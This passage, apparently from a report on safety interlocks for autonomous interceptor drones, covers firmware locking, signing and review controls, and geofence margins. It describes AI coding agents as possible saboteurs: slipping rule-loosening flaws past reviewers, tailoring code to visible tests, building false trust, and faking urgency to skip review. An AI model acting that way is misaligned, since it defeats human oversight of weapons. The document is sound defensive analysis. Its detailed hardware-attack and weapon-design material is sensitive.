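In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Trust Anchor module, which is part of secure boot in many of Cisco's network devices. The module used an FPGA, a logic chip whose circuit is set by a configuration file. Firmware Security's copy of Cisco's advisory, *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability (CVE-2019-1649, cisco-sa-20190513-secureboot)* (2019), attributes the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages updates to this chip. An attacker with high privileges on the device's operating system could write a modified configuration file. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned in *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) that the change to the root of trust would persist.

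The advisories call the attacker "local", which here means logged in. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) noted that combining the flaw with another in the devices' web interface might allow a remote attack. Software alone could therefore rewrite the part that everything else trusted. Cisco promised software fixes, but a device damaged by an attack might need new hardware.

The Cisco case is the documented failure closest to what the interceptor has to withstand. If the safety processor were an FPGA that loaded its circuit from flash, and the mission computer could write to that flash, an AI agent with full control of the mission computer would be in the same position as the attacker in that case, even if the chip were called a hardware root of trust.

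Caliptra had a related problem. Its updatable firmware accepts more than 100 commands from the surrounding system. MacDonald and colleagues report that the firmware, though nobody had corrupted it, carried out certain commands without checking whether the caller had the necessary privileges. That could have let ordinary software disable the chip or read and write memory that should have been off limits. The interceptor's safety processor accepts only three kinds of message, which makes a mistake like this much easier to find.

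### Failures that required the chip in hand

Most of the best-known failures are of a different kind. To exploit a flaw in the boot ROM of some Apple devices, also from 2019, someone had to plug the device into a computer while it started up in a special mode, and restarting the device undid the attack's effects (NVD's *CVE-2019-8900 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws). Because the faulty code was in ROM, CERT/CC concluded that only a device with a different chip was certain to be immune. Researchers have since found another such flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that it also requires physical access, that it can't be fixed on affected devices, and that later chips appear to be unaffected.

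Raspberry Pi has been unusually open about this kind of weakness. In 2024 it offered a prize for extracting a secret from the one-time programmable memory of its RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks in early 2025, and a team the company had hired found a further weakness. The attackers disturbed the chip's power, fired a laser at it or used similar laboratory methods. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, emphasizes that the attacks succeeded even though the chip has circuits to detect such interference. In September 2026, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* described another laser attack, which turned the chip's debugging functions back on after its owner had permanently disabled them.

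An AI-written update cannot grind open a chip and aim a laser at it, so these cases matter little when the threat is software. They matter more if an interceptor is captured, but its safety processor holds no secret shared across the fleet. It holds only public numbers and, if it supports attestation, a secret unique to that device.

A chip can still misread one-time programmable memory, as the RP2350 results show. In one attack, the fuses kept their values, but disturbing the chip's power caused it to read them incorrectly and start with the wrong configuration. This is another reason to give the safety processor its own power supply, since a mission computer that controlled the voltage could try to cause similar faults through software.

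The company had no fix for two of the flaws, which will probably have to wait for a new version of the chip. For two others, customers could burn additional fuses to switch off the vulnerable function, but one of those fuses also removes the ability to update the chip's firmware over USB.

### What permanent code costs

If the safety processor's program is stored in ROM or locked fuses, no AI can alter it in a finished interceptor drone, however capable the AI is and whoever approved its work. But if the program has a fault, every interceptor has the same fault until technicians replace the chips. An AI could cause that fault if it helped write the program before the manufacturer locked it.

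A designer can use fuses to allow some later changes, but only in one direction. For example, the program could read a spare fuse that, once burned, cuts the consent period from ten seconds to five. Technicians with a direct connection to the chip could burn the fuse to tighten the rule, and nobody could loosen it afterward. This works only for changes that the designer foresaw.

The usual reply to the larger problem is that the program can be small enough to check completely before anyone freezes it. This is a good reply, but short code can still contain bugs. MacDonald and colleagues' tool, which uses AI agents to look for bugs, scanned 1,300 lines of OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage and found three security-relevant bugs that the maintainers had not known about. At the same rate, a 500-line safety program would contain 1.15 such bugs on average and have about a 32 percent chance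 of containing none (e^(−1.15)). This estimate is rough, and it may be too high because "security-relevant" includes missing defenses against physical attack, which software could not exploit. However, a single scan probably misses bugs, since 16 of the 25 issues from five scans of a Caliptra program turned up in only one scan.

### How small is small enough

Testing every possible input would settle the matter, and for some parts of rule 2 it is practical. The program has to compare a message's expiry time with the clock. If both are 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 combinations, which would take a chip about 585,000 years to test at a million per second. But a twenty-minute flight lasts only 12,000 tenths of a second, so a time counted in tenths fits in 14 bits. That leaves 2^28 combinations, or about 268 million, which the chip can test in about four and a half minutes.

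The designer can shorten the message counter in the same way. One message every half second for twenty minutes makes 2,400, which fits in 12 bits, so comparing a new counter with the last accepted one takes 2^24 tests, or seventeen seconds at a million tests a second. Testing each stored value against each new value also covers every possible sequence of messages, because the result depends only on those two numbers. The designer has to keep the comparisons separate and combine their yes-or-no results in a final step, because testing them together would multiply the combinations and take far too long.

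This method won't work for the signature check, because a signature alone has hundreds or thousands of bits. The check needs a mathematical proof, like the one for the seL4 kernel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) calls seL4 the most significant achievement in practical formal verification and says later proofs covered the compiled program the processor runs. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying 500 lines would take six or seven person-months, though the arithmetic in a signature check is probably harder to verify than typical code.

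Newer proofs still rest on assumptions, as seL4's does. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware for a Ledger device that signs transactions. The proof covers the application's logic, but people still have to trust the compilers, the interpreter that runs the compiled code, and the firmware that interacts with the hardware. Exhaustive tests on the finished chip help fill this gap because they run the real program on the real hardware. Neither the proof nor the tests will show that ten seconds was the wrong choice.

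In practice, "small" means a few hundred lines. Each comparison should depend on no more than about 30 bits so that engineers can test every case on the chip, and the signature check should be proved correct. Adding the fence, encrypted messaging or a recovery mode soon makes the program too large to freeze with confidence.

### A lock for the interceptor

Antifuse one-time programmable memory is the best choice for the interceptor's program and fixed settings. The manufacturer writes the memory in its own factory, reads back every chip on a separate machine to compare it with the approved version, and then burns the bits that block further writing and disable debugging. The processor runs the program directly from this memory. The chip sits on a small plug-in board inside the sealed case, so technicians can replace it without replacing the drone.

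ROM would protect the firmware slightly better, but each correction would require a new order from a chip factory, adding cost and delay. Antifuse memory gives each finished drone nearly the same protection and lets the manufacturer put a corrected program into the next batch within days. It also complies with the fuze manual's ban on reprogramming. An antifuse is a physical connection rather than a stored charge, so it suits a drone that may spend twenty years in storage.

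Flash memory with a write-protect switch is a serious alternative because it would make repairs much cheaper. Technicians would open the case, move the switch and load the new program from a laptop. But that laptop runs software that somebody updates, and it may well have an AI assistant on it. If the laptop were compromised, it could rewrite the safety processor's firmware in every interceptor that came through the depot. Technicians would also have to return the switch to the right position in every interceptor, and a plant with staff on site failed to do this in the TRITON case. Flash is a sensible choice for prototypes without warheads, while engineers are still finding mistakes, but they should move to antifuse memory before anyone loads explosives.

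Locking the firmware makes repairs slow and expensive, because fixing an error means replacing the board. If the military had 50,000 interceptors and each board took half an hour to replace, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve person-years. In the meantime, commanders might have to withdraw the whole fleet and leave airbases with less protection. Locking could therefore be the wrong choice for a program that is long or likely to change. Here the program is short, and the fuze's physical locks would still protect the crew at launch if the program had an error. Pentagon reviewers who want proof that developers can quickly correct unintended behavior can look to the mission computer, which remains easy to update and would be the source of most such behavior.

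With this lock, the safety processor does not need secure boot, because there is no later program to check. To catch damage, it needs only the simple memory check that the fuze manual describes. Secure boot and version fuses belong on the mission computer. Attestation is useful on both because it lets the console detect a missed update or the wrong replacement board before launch.

The public numbers that the safety processor uses to check a console's consent messages are harder to freeze, because consoles break, get lost and are captured. If the memory held only one console's numbers, losing that console would make the drone useless. The designer can instead freeze the public numbers of a single master key. Each console then carries a certificate, a short file signed with the master key that lists the console's own public numbers, and the safety processor checks the certificate before it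 checks the message. Certificates should expire after a few weeks so that a lost console's certificate stops working, and the safety processor would have to learn the date over the launch-box cable. Whoever holds the master key can authorize a new console for every interceptor in the fleet without changing the firmware.

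## Deciding who can approve a firmware update

Locking the safety processor's program does not remove the need for human approval. People approve that program once, before the factory writes it into antifuse memory, and decide who may use the master key that authorizes new consoles. They also sign a new mission computer release every three weeks while the interceptor is in service.

### What a signature cannot check

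The main objection to relying on signed firmware is that a root of trust checks who signed an update but not what the update does. For example, a coding assistant might rewrite the interceptor's video software, and the new version might sometimes show the operator a frame from several seconds ago. If the reviewer misses the fault and the manufacturer signs the release, every drone will accept the update, even with a better security chip.

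The objection is correct, and cryptography cannot resolve it. The locked interlock limits the damage, because faulty video software can mislead the operator but cannot forge consent. The objection also applies fully to the safety processor's own program before the factory freezes it.

The interlock therefore depends partly on what happens to code after an AI writes it and before a drone runs it. Engineers can make this process more secure by requiring several signers, an independent rebuild, a log of releases, an offline signing room and a physical action at each weapon.

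### Several signers

If one person holds the signing key, an agent needs to steal one key or mislead one person. The manufacturer can instead split the key so that several people must cooperate. In the textbook RSA signature, h^d mod n, the signing key is d. Suppose that d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and that each of three signers holds one part. Each signer raises the fingerprint h to their own part, and a computer multiplies the results:

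h^d₁ × h^d₂ × h^d₃ = h^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = h^d (mod n)

In a toy example, the modulus n is 33, the public exponent e is 3, the private exponent d is 7, and the fingerprint h is 2. The private exponent is split into 1, 2 and 4. The signers raise the fingerprint to their parts and get 2, 4 and 16. The product is 128, and the signature is the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. The weapon cubes 29 to get 24,389, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the fingerprint. The weapon's checking code does not need to change, and nobody has to reassemble the whole key.

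If every part of the signing key is needed, losing one part blocks all future updates, so practical schemes often let any three of five signers approve. If each signer has a 2 percent chance a year of losing control of their part to an attacker, independently of the others, the chance that the attacker gets at least three parts in a year is about one in 13,000. With a single key, it would be one in 50.

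To satisfy the June 2026 presidential memorandum, the interceptor could require two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from a government office. Each organization would split its own key.

Extra signers make the key harder to steal or misuse. They make the decision better only if each of them examines the update.

### Rebuilding from source

Signers approve a file of machine code that they cannot easily read, so they need evidence that it came from the source code that people reviewed. A second team can provide that evidence by compiling the reviewed source on its own computers and comparing the result with the manufacturer's file bit by bit. If the two files differ, the release stops until somebody explains why.

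This works only if the same source always compiles to the same file. Compilers often write the date or a folder name into the program, so engineers have to remove such details first.

A rebuild shows that nobody altered the program after review, but it can't reveal a poor review because both teams would compile the faulty video software in exactly the same way.

### A log of releases

A log makes it hard to approve a release secretly. Each entry can contain a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

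entry fingerprint = H(previous entry fingerprint, fingerprint of the new release)

H is a hash function. Altering or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone with an earlier copy of the log will notice.

Some open-source projects publish logs like this. The military would probably keep the interceptor's log internal, or publish only the fingerprints, which would still reveal how often the drone gets updates. The operator's console could block a drone's launch if the firmware in its attestation report was not in the log.

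The log works well for detecting a stolen key, as long as someone reads it, because the thief either leaves an entry that no signer recognizes or produces an update that the console rejects. It would not reveal a hidden flaw in an ordinary release, because the entry would look like every other one.

### An offline signing room

The signing computer can sit in a locked room with no network connection. Staff bring the update in on a disc, compare its fingerprint with the one from the independent rebuild, and have each signer use their part of the key. They carry the signature out on another disc.

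If the signing computer is kept offline, an agent that controls the manufacturer's network cannot copy the key or request a signature. The signing room should not contain an AI assistant either, even to help fill in the forms. Write-once discs are better than USB drives because nothing can alter the file after the staff have checked it.

The signing room protects the key, but it doesn't ensure that the people in it use good judgment. After dozens of releases, comparing fingerprints becomes routine, and staff may start to skip it.

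### A physical act at each weapon

Finally, each weapon can refuse an update until someone flips a switch inside its case or connects a cable. Even an attacker with all the keys could not change the whole fleet remotely.

Suppose the military has 10,000 weapons and each update takes a technician 20 minutes. Updating all of them would take about 3,333 hours. Fifty technicians would need about 67 hours each, or more than eight working days. This is manageable for an occasional important correction, but the interceptor's updates come every three weeks, and a technician works only 120 hours in that time at 40 hours a week. Updating by hand would permanently take up more than half of the fifty technicians' time, not counting travel between airbases.

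The technician also can't judge the update and can confirm only that one was due. Most of the benefit of requiring the technician's approval comes from the delay, which gives people time to notice a problem before it reaches every drone. The military could get much of the same benefit by sending each release to a hundred drones and waiting a week before sending it to the rest.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

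Two well-known attacks on civilian software show how these defenses would perform.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company's build system. Their malware waited for Orion to start compiling, swapped one source file for an altered version, and put the original back afterwards, so the source code that SolarWinds' developers would have reviewed was clean. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it from March 2020. Roughly 18,000 customers installed an affected version before the security company FireEye exposed the attack that December.

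XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions and became a trusted maintainer. Meanwhile, other accounts pressed the original maintainer to give up more control. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with a back door. Part of it was disguised as test data, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test and development versions of Linux.

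| Defense | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | AI-written flaw that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signers | Little help, because the release looked normal | Possible help, because Jia Tan could publish a release alone | Helps only if the signers review the code separately |
| Independent rebuild | Would probably have exposed it, because the program did not match the source | Would have exposed it if the team had built from the repository instead of the release package | No help |
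| Log of releases | Little help beyond identifying affected versions | Little help beyond identifying affected versions | Little help beyond identifying affected drones |
| Offline signing room | Little help, because the company would have signed the altered file there | Little help, because Jia Tan was a legitimate signer | No help |
| Physical act or staged release | Would have slowed the spread | Slow adoption did limit the damage | Slows the spread |

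An independent rebuild does best against these attacks and takes little human effort, since computers do most of the work. But the last column matters most for AI-written code. None of the defenses detects a flaw in the source unless a person finds it, and XZ Utils shows that a contributor who does useful work for two years can earn enough trust that people stop looking closely. AI agents may try to do this much faster. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, an agent invented identities without first doing years of useful work.

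### How well people review AI-written code

Several reviewers should catch more flaws than one reviewer. If three people each miss a certain flaw 30 percent of the time and work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. But if all three rely entirely on the same AI tool to point out problems, and the tool misses the flaw 30 percent of the time, the chance that all three miss it is still 30 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

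With the invented figures used earlier for the interceptor, AI would write 13.6 rule-loosening changes over twenty years. Three independent reviewers would let through 0.37 of them on average, with about a 31 percent chance of letting through at least one. Three reviewers who shared one tool would let through about four on average, and at least one would almost certainly reach the fleet.

Two reviewers who rely on the same tool can miss the same fault in a firmware update, just as two fuze locks made from one bad batch of metal can fail together. Their reviews are still partly independent, because each reviewer notices some things without the tool.

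There is too little evidence about real reviewers. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), written by a committee of outside experts, collects several studies of the code itself. Pearce and colleagues found common security weaknesses in upwards of 40 percent of the code that GitHub Copilot generated. Fu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 24 to 29 percent of AI-generated code that developers had added to open-source projects. Fu's result is more useful here because a developer had presumably looked at the code and accepted it in each case.

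Neither study measured how often a careful reviewer catches a flaw, and open-source volunteers are not weapon engineers. The assistants were several generations old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but that could make people less careful. The DoD's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, a guide for military software teams, warns that developers may trust output too much when it "looks right" and lose skills as they hand over more of the design work. It recommends treating AI output like a junior developer's work, "always review, never assume." That advice is sensible for a navigation function, but it is harder to follow late in a release, after hundreds of changes have been fine.

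AI tools can also improve review. MacDonald and colleagues' agents found security bugs in OpenTitan that its maintainers had missed, and the Pentagon guide encourages teams to explore tools that review human-written code. Banning them would probably lose useful help, but the program should make sure that reviewers do not all rely on the same tools. For the interceptor's safety processor, one reviewer could read the source without AI, another could use a tool from a different company than the one whose model wrote the code, and a third could work only from the written rule and the finished program. They should record their findings before they talk to each other.

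### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

The Department of War's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01), covers firmware. It applies to early research and prototypes only once they move into acquisition or operational use.

The instruction requires a risk-based review process in which, at a minimum, a human approves AI-generated changes to safety-critical and security-critical functions. Before any AI-generated code is added to a project, someone must explicitly check it for safety implications, logical errors and "subtle bugs", among other things. The instruction treats such code as "unverified input" but requires only "the same or similar" review and testing as for human-written code. The interceptor's manufacturer could therefore comply without giving AI-written changes any extra scrutiny.

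The instruction is more useful against attacks like the one on SolarWinds. It requires software to come from an automated build process that protects it from tampering and produces a verifiable record, called provenance, of where the software came from and how it was built. Security testers must try to break into the build pipelines and source code repositories as well as the finished programs. But a build system that attackers control might produce a false record, so provenance is weaker evidence than a second team's rebuild. The instruction mentions reproducible builds only as something to consider when choosing third-party components.

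The required record lists the AI models that teams used "to generate or test software." If investigators later found that a model tended to drop position checks, they could search the record for every release it was used on.

The instruction lets each program decide how many reviewers a change needs and whether the person who approves it can be the developer who asked the AI for it. It also has no specific rule for AI tools that help the reviewer. Under its general rules on AI, such a tool would need formal authorization and probably measured performance benchmarks, but an approver could still rely entirely on the tool's summary. If the tool only explains code and doesn't generate or test it, the team might not have to record which model it was. One engineer could therefore approve a change to a safety-critical function after reading a summary by the same model that wrote the change, and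 the program could claim to have followed the instruction.

The rules fit retrained models less well than they fit code. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on training data, tracing models and deciding when to retrain, and concluded that program offices were left to interpret scattered documents. Their policy list dates from November 2025. The new instruction helps somewhat by requiring teams to verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI capability and to monitor them afterwards, but it does not explain how an approver should judge whether new weights are safe to sign.

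### The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapon software

The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) sets much stricter rules for software that helps to target, arm or launch a nuclear weapon. Its most demanding review, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, applies to any software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal, such as the command to arm, and to any other program that shares memory with such software.

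| Question | Instruction 8430.01 | Air Force cross-check analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A human, with no stated independence from the developer | An organization in a different company or a separate branch of government |
| What do they look for? | Vulnerabilities, safety problems and errors | The same, plus deliberate sabotage |
| Does anyone rebuild the program? | No general requirement | The reviewers should recompile it and compare it bit for bit |
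| Does it cover settings? | The AI review rules name code, scripts and automated tests | Configuration files, external parameters and data files count as software |
| What may developers know about the review? | No rule | Reviewers may not share their methods with the developers |

To keep reviewers independent, a developer may not hire someone from the review team onto the same program for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer. Error reports must not reveal which check found the error, so developers cannot learn to write code that passes the checks. Reviewers report suspected sabotage directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office. Developers must also obtain their compilers without the seller knowing they are for a nuclear weapon, so that nobody can target the weapon by planting malicious code in a compiler.

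These rules suit AI-written code, although the Air Force wrote them with human saboteurs in mind. Reviewers who assume a flaw might be deliberate do not have to decide whether an AI was careless or deceptive. The secrecy matters too, because a coding agent that can see the tests may adjust its code to pass them. The manual also applies the rules to auto-generated source code, which should be easy for reviewers to understand and audit. An enormous AI-written change that works but that nobody can follow would fail that standard.

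The Air Force applies the same rules to chip designs. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language that looks like program code, and tools turn the description into hardware. An AI can write that description as easily as it writes software, so a custom safety chip for the interceptor would need the same review as a program. The review should cover the finished circuit as well as the description, because the tools can introduce errors.

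The Air Force requires reviewers to obtain their tools separately from the developers, but not to use different tools. Two organizations could therefore independently buy the same AI review assistant and miss the same problems. For compilers, the Air Force prefers that both use the same one, because a bit-for-bit comparison would not work otherwise. Some of these details may have changed, since the Air Force was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

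Putting all seventeen of the interceptor's yearly updates through this process would be impractical, but the manual suggests an alternative. The Air Force does not consider a component to affect a critical signal if it only passes the signal along, without interpreting it, and cannot alter it without the receiver detecting the change. Later updates to that component may need only selective retesting. The interceptor's mission computer handles the operator's signed consent messages this way, so the full analysis could be done once, on the safety processor's program, before the factory locks it.

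### The cost of a late update

Careful approval takes time, and late corrections can also kill people. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the system kept time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted the count to seconds, and its 24-bit registers made the result slightly too small. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million ticks, it had grown to 0.34 seconds, so the radar was searching 687 meters from the right place.

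On 11 February the Army received Israeli data that showed the error after eight hours of use, and on 16 February it released corrected software. The software took ten days to reach Dhahran, arriving on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO reported that the Army blamed the delay on having to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Installing each update also meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

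The Patriot case shows the danger of making every update slow. If an update would let the interceptor's mission computer recognize a new type of attack drone, people could die because of an extra week of review. But the case is weaker evidence against locking an interlock, because the soldiers could have corrected the error without an update by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army sent a warning on 21 February about "very long run times" but didn't give a number of hours. An exact instruction could have reached the battery by radio within minutes.

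The interceptor's safety processor also counts in tenths of a second, so its program should compare whole numbers without converting them, and the clock should restart before each flight. The manufacturer needs a way to send crews precise instructions quickly, because a workaround may be the only fast response to a fault in a program that nobody can update.

The program should set up a faster route for emergency updates to the mission computer in advance. This route can skip the staged release, but it should keep both signatures and the independent rebuild, which computers can finish in hours. Somebody also has to define an emergency beforehand, because an agent could avoid scrutiny by making an ordinary change look urgent. The faster route is easier to accept because the interlock is locked, so even a bad emergency update cannot arm the warhead inside the launch box or produce an operator's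 consent.

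## Which targeting rules can be fixed in hardware

Rules 1 and 2 of the interceptor now depend on parts that no software update can change. Rule 3 keeps the warhead inert outside a fenced area, and rule 4 allows attacks on drones but never on people. A designer could store both rules in the same permanent memory, but enforcing them requires much more information from outside the chip.

Write protection does not cover a rule's inputs, so an AI that controls the position sensor, the map or the recognition model can satisfy a locked rule without changing it. For example, if the mission computer supplied the drone's position, it could report that the drone was over the airbase when it was over a town ten kilometers away.

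### Five kinds of targeting constraint

The table covers five common constraints, including the limits on time and area that the Department of Defense asks for in Directive 3000.09.

| Constraint | Inputs it needs | Who could falsify them | How often it must change | Can a designer lock it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock and a start signal | Almost nobody, if the safety processor has its own clock and power | Every mission, up to a fixed maximum | Yes, both the check and the maximum |
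| Geographic fence | The drone's position and the fence's coordinates | The mission computer, if it supplies the position; anyone who transmits false satellite signals; whoever draws the fence | Every deployment | The check and a maximum distance from launch, but not the fence itself |
| Protected-site list | The target's position and a current list of hospitals, schools and similar sites | All of the above, and whoever compiles the list | Whenever a site opens, moves or turns out to be missing | Only the requirement to carry a recent, signed list |
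| Target type | Camera images and a recognition model | Whoever trains or updates the model; the mission computer; an enemy using decoys | Whenever new targets appear | No, although a simple physical condition can replace part of it |
| Response to attack only | Evidence that an attack has happened, and who carried it out | The enemy, the weapon's own operators, and software that combines sensor data | Whenever the rules of engagement change | No, beyond requiring a person's consent |

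The time limit is the easiest rule to fix in hardware. The manufacturer could burn a two-hour maximum into a loitering munition's permanent memory, and the crew could set a shorter limit, such as forty minutes. An AI that rewrote the mission plan could then extend the attack window to two hours but no further.

A fence and a protected-site list both contain coordinates, but an interceptor with no fence file cannot arm anywhere, while one whose list omits a hospital can attack that hospital. A coding assistant that drops a line while merging two files could therefore remove a site's protection by accident. One remedy is to let the crew add sites on its own, but to require a government office's signature on any list that leaves out an existing site. Anyone who can add sites could also disable the interceptor by listing false hospitals across the airbase, so the console should show the crew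 every addition.

### The fence's margin

The safety processor has to open the arming switch before the drone crosses the fence. Suppose that the interceptor flies at 50 meters per second, that 0.4 seconds pass between measuring the position and opening the switch, and that the measured position can be wrong by up to 30 meters. The margin is then

speed × delay + position error = 50 × 0.4 + 30 = 50 meters.

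If the receiver measures the drone's position as exactly 50 meters inside the fence, the drone may actually be only 20 meters inside, and it will travel those 20 meters while the system reacts. The safety processor should therefore allow arming only when the measured position is more than 50 meters inside.

A margin inside a fence takes up a larger share of a small area than of a large one. A 50-meter margin reduces a square 500 meters on a side to a usable square 400 meters on a side, so the crew loses 36 percent of the area. In a square two kilometers on a side, the same margin takes up about 10 percent.

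The assumed delay requires a fairly quick receiver. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) tested a fence on a small quadcopter with a cheap satellite receiver and measured a total delay of 1.033 seconds. About one second of that came from the receiver, which updated its position only once a second. With that total delay, the interceptor's margin would grow to about 82 meters, and the 500-meter square would lose more than half its area. A receiver that reports five times a second adds at most 0.2 seconds and leaves another 0.2 for the check and the switch.

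That experiment enforced the fence from outside the drone, with a ground station that jams the drone's radio link. The method works whatever firmware the drone is running, which is useful if the concern is a bad update. But it would do little against a weapon that can finish its attack without a radio link.

If an aircraft keeps receiving imprecise positions, the errors can also add up to a large deviation from its planned path. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft that strayed across its fence several times, possibly because of flawed position estimates.

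The 50-meter margin keeps the drone from being armed outside the fence, but the drone can still fly past it. Braking from 50 meters per second at 8 meters per second squared takes another 156 meters, so the drone would have to start braking 206 meters before the fence. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes a system called Safeguard that surrounds a no-fly zone with two boundaries, an outer one for warnings and an inner one for ending the flight. Similarly, the interceptor's mission computer could brake at 206 meters, and its safety processor, which cannot steer, could open the switch at 50. A bad update could then interfere with the braking but not the switch. If the warhead's fragments could hurt people beyond the fence, the 50-meter margin must grow by the distance they fly, so fragments that fly 40 meters would require a 90-meter margin.

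The designer can keep the safety processor's program short enough to freeze by giving rule 3 a second safety chip, with its own switch in the same arming circuit. The warhead can arm only if both switches close, so a bug in the fence program cannot weaken the consent rule. A simple fence shape also keeps the program short. For a rectangle, the chip compares two coordinates with four limits. If it counts in whole meters from the launch box, 14 bits per coordinate cover about eight kilometers in each direction, and engineers can test every combination in about four and a half minutes, as with the expiry times.

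### False positions

The 30-meter allowance covers ordinary errors, such as signals that bounce off buildings. A deliberately false position can be wrong by any amount.

Connecting the satellite receiver directly to the fence chip, without going through the mission computer, removes the easiest way to falsify the chip's position data. But the receiver runs its own firmware, which its manufacturer may update, and an AI-written change to that firmware could shift every position it reports. The receiver therefore needs the same kind of lock as the safety processor, or at least must be impossible to update from the mission computer.

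An enemy can also interfere with the receiver from outside. Satellite signals are very weak at the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate but can still be jammed. If jamming leaves the chip with no position, the switch stays open.

An inertial sensor provides an independent check because it needs no signal from outside. It measures acceleration and rotation, and the fence chip adds these up to estimate how far the drone has moved from the launch box. Small errors add up as well. If the sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error after t seconds is

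½ × 0.01 × t² = 0.005t² meters.

The position error is 18 meters after one minute, 30 meters after 77 seconds and 450 meters after five minutes. Errors in sensing the drone's tilt would add to it.

The fence chip should allow arming only if both estimates independently put the drone far enough inside the fence. The satellite estimate always needs a margin of 50 meters. The inertial estimate needs 20 meters for the delay plus its growing error, or 38 meters after one minute. If an enemy fakes the satellite signal, the inertial estimate still keeps the armed drone inside. In a square fence two kilometers on a side with the launch box in the middle, the inertial margin covers the whole square after a little over seven minutes, and the interceptor can no longer arm. This would be acceptable for a quick flight to meet an attack drone, but not for a twenty-minute patrol.

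Regularly correcting the inertial estimate with satellite positions, as most navigation systems do, would defeat the purpose, because a false signal could then gradually drag both estimates to the wrong place. The airbase could instead put up its own radio beacons at known points and have them sign their messages.

Proving that such a system works takes a lot of testing. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) describes a geofence for an automated ground vehicle, built from radio tags and fixed anchors. In two of the setups tested, the vehicle stopped about 35 to 37 centimeters short of the danger zone on average, over 50 runs each. The paper estimates that a real safety guarantee would take 16,369 runs of each setup, and concludes that nobody can guarantee a fence without guaranteeing each component, including the tags, anchors, communications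 and processors.

Neither check helps if somebody draws the fence in the wrong place. The console's small signing device should sign the fence, just as it signs consent, and the fence chip should hold a permanent maximum distance, such as three kilometers from the launch box. If an AI planning tool put the fence over a distant town, the chip would then reject the file.

### What can stand in for target recognition

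Rule 4 depends on telling drones from people, which only the recognition model does. The manufacturer could freeze the model's weights in permanent memory. This would stop a bad update from changing what the interceptor attacks, but it would preserve the model's existing mistakes and leave it unable to recognize new attack drones.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how the performance of such models can drop quickly in conditions missing from their training data, even when a human would expect the difference not to matter. For example, a model trained on vehicles in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Validation may not reveal the problem if it covers only a few kinds of terrain.

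The fence chip can instead enforce a cruder rule by keeping its switch open whenever the interceptor is less than 50 meters above the launch box, as measured by a pressure sensor like the one considered for rule 1. On flat ground, almost everyone is below that height. If the model labeled a soldier as a drone and the interceptor dived at him, the switch would reopen on the way down. That would make the warhead inert if the fuze can return to a safe state, but the interceptor could still hit him.

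With this substitute for rule 4, the interceptor could not destroy drones below 50 meters, and attack drones often fly low. The substitute also would not protect people on a nearby hill or in a helicopter. A crew might reasonably decide that the lost interceptions matter more than the protection it does give. The loitering munition cannot use this substitute at all, because its targets are on the ground among the people it must not attack.

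### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, proposed a much more ambitious interlock, which would check each attack against the laws of war. The governor is a program that sits between a robot's control software and the parts that carry out its actions. It works as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
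2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark."
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks that the orders require an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the attack if they do not.
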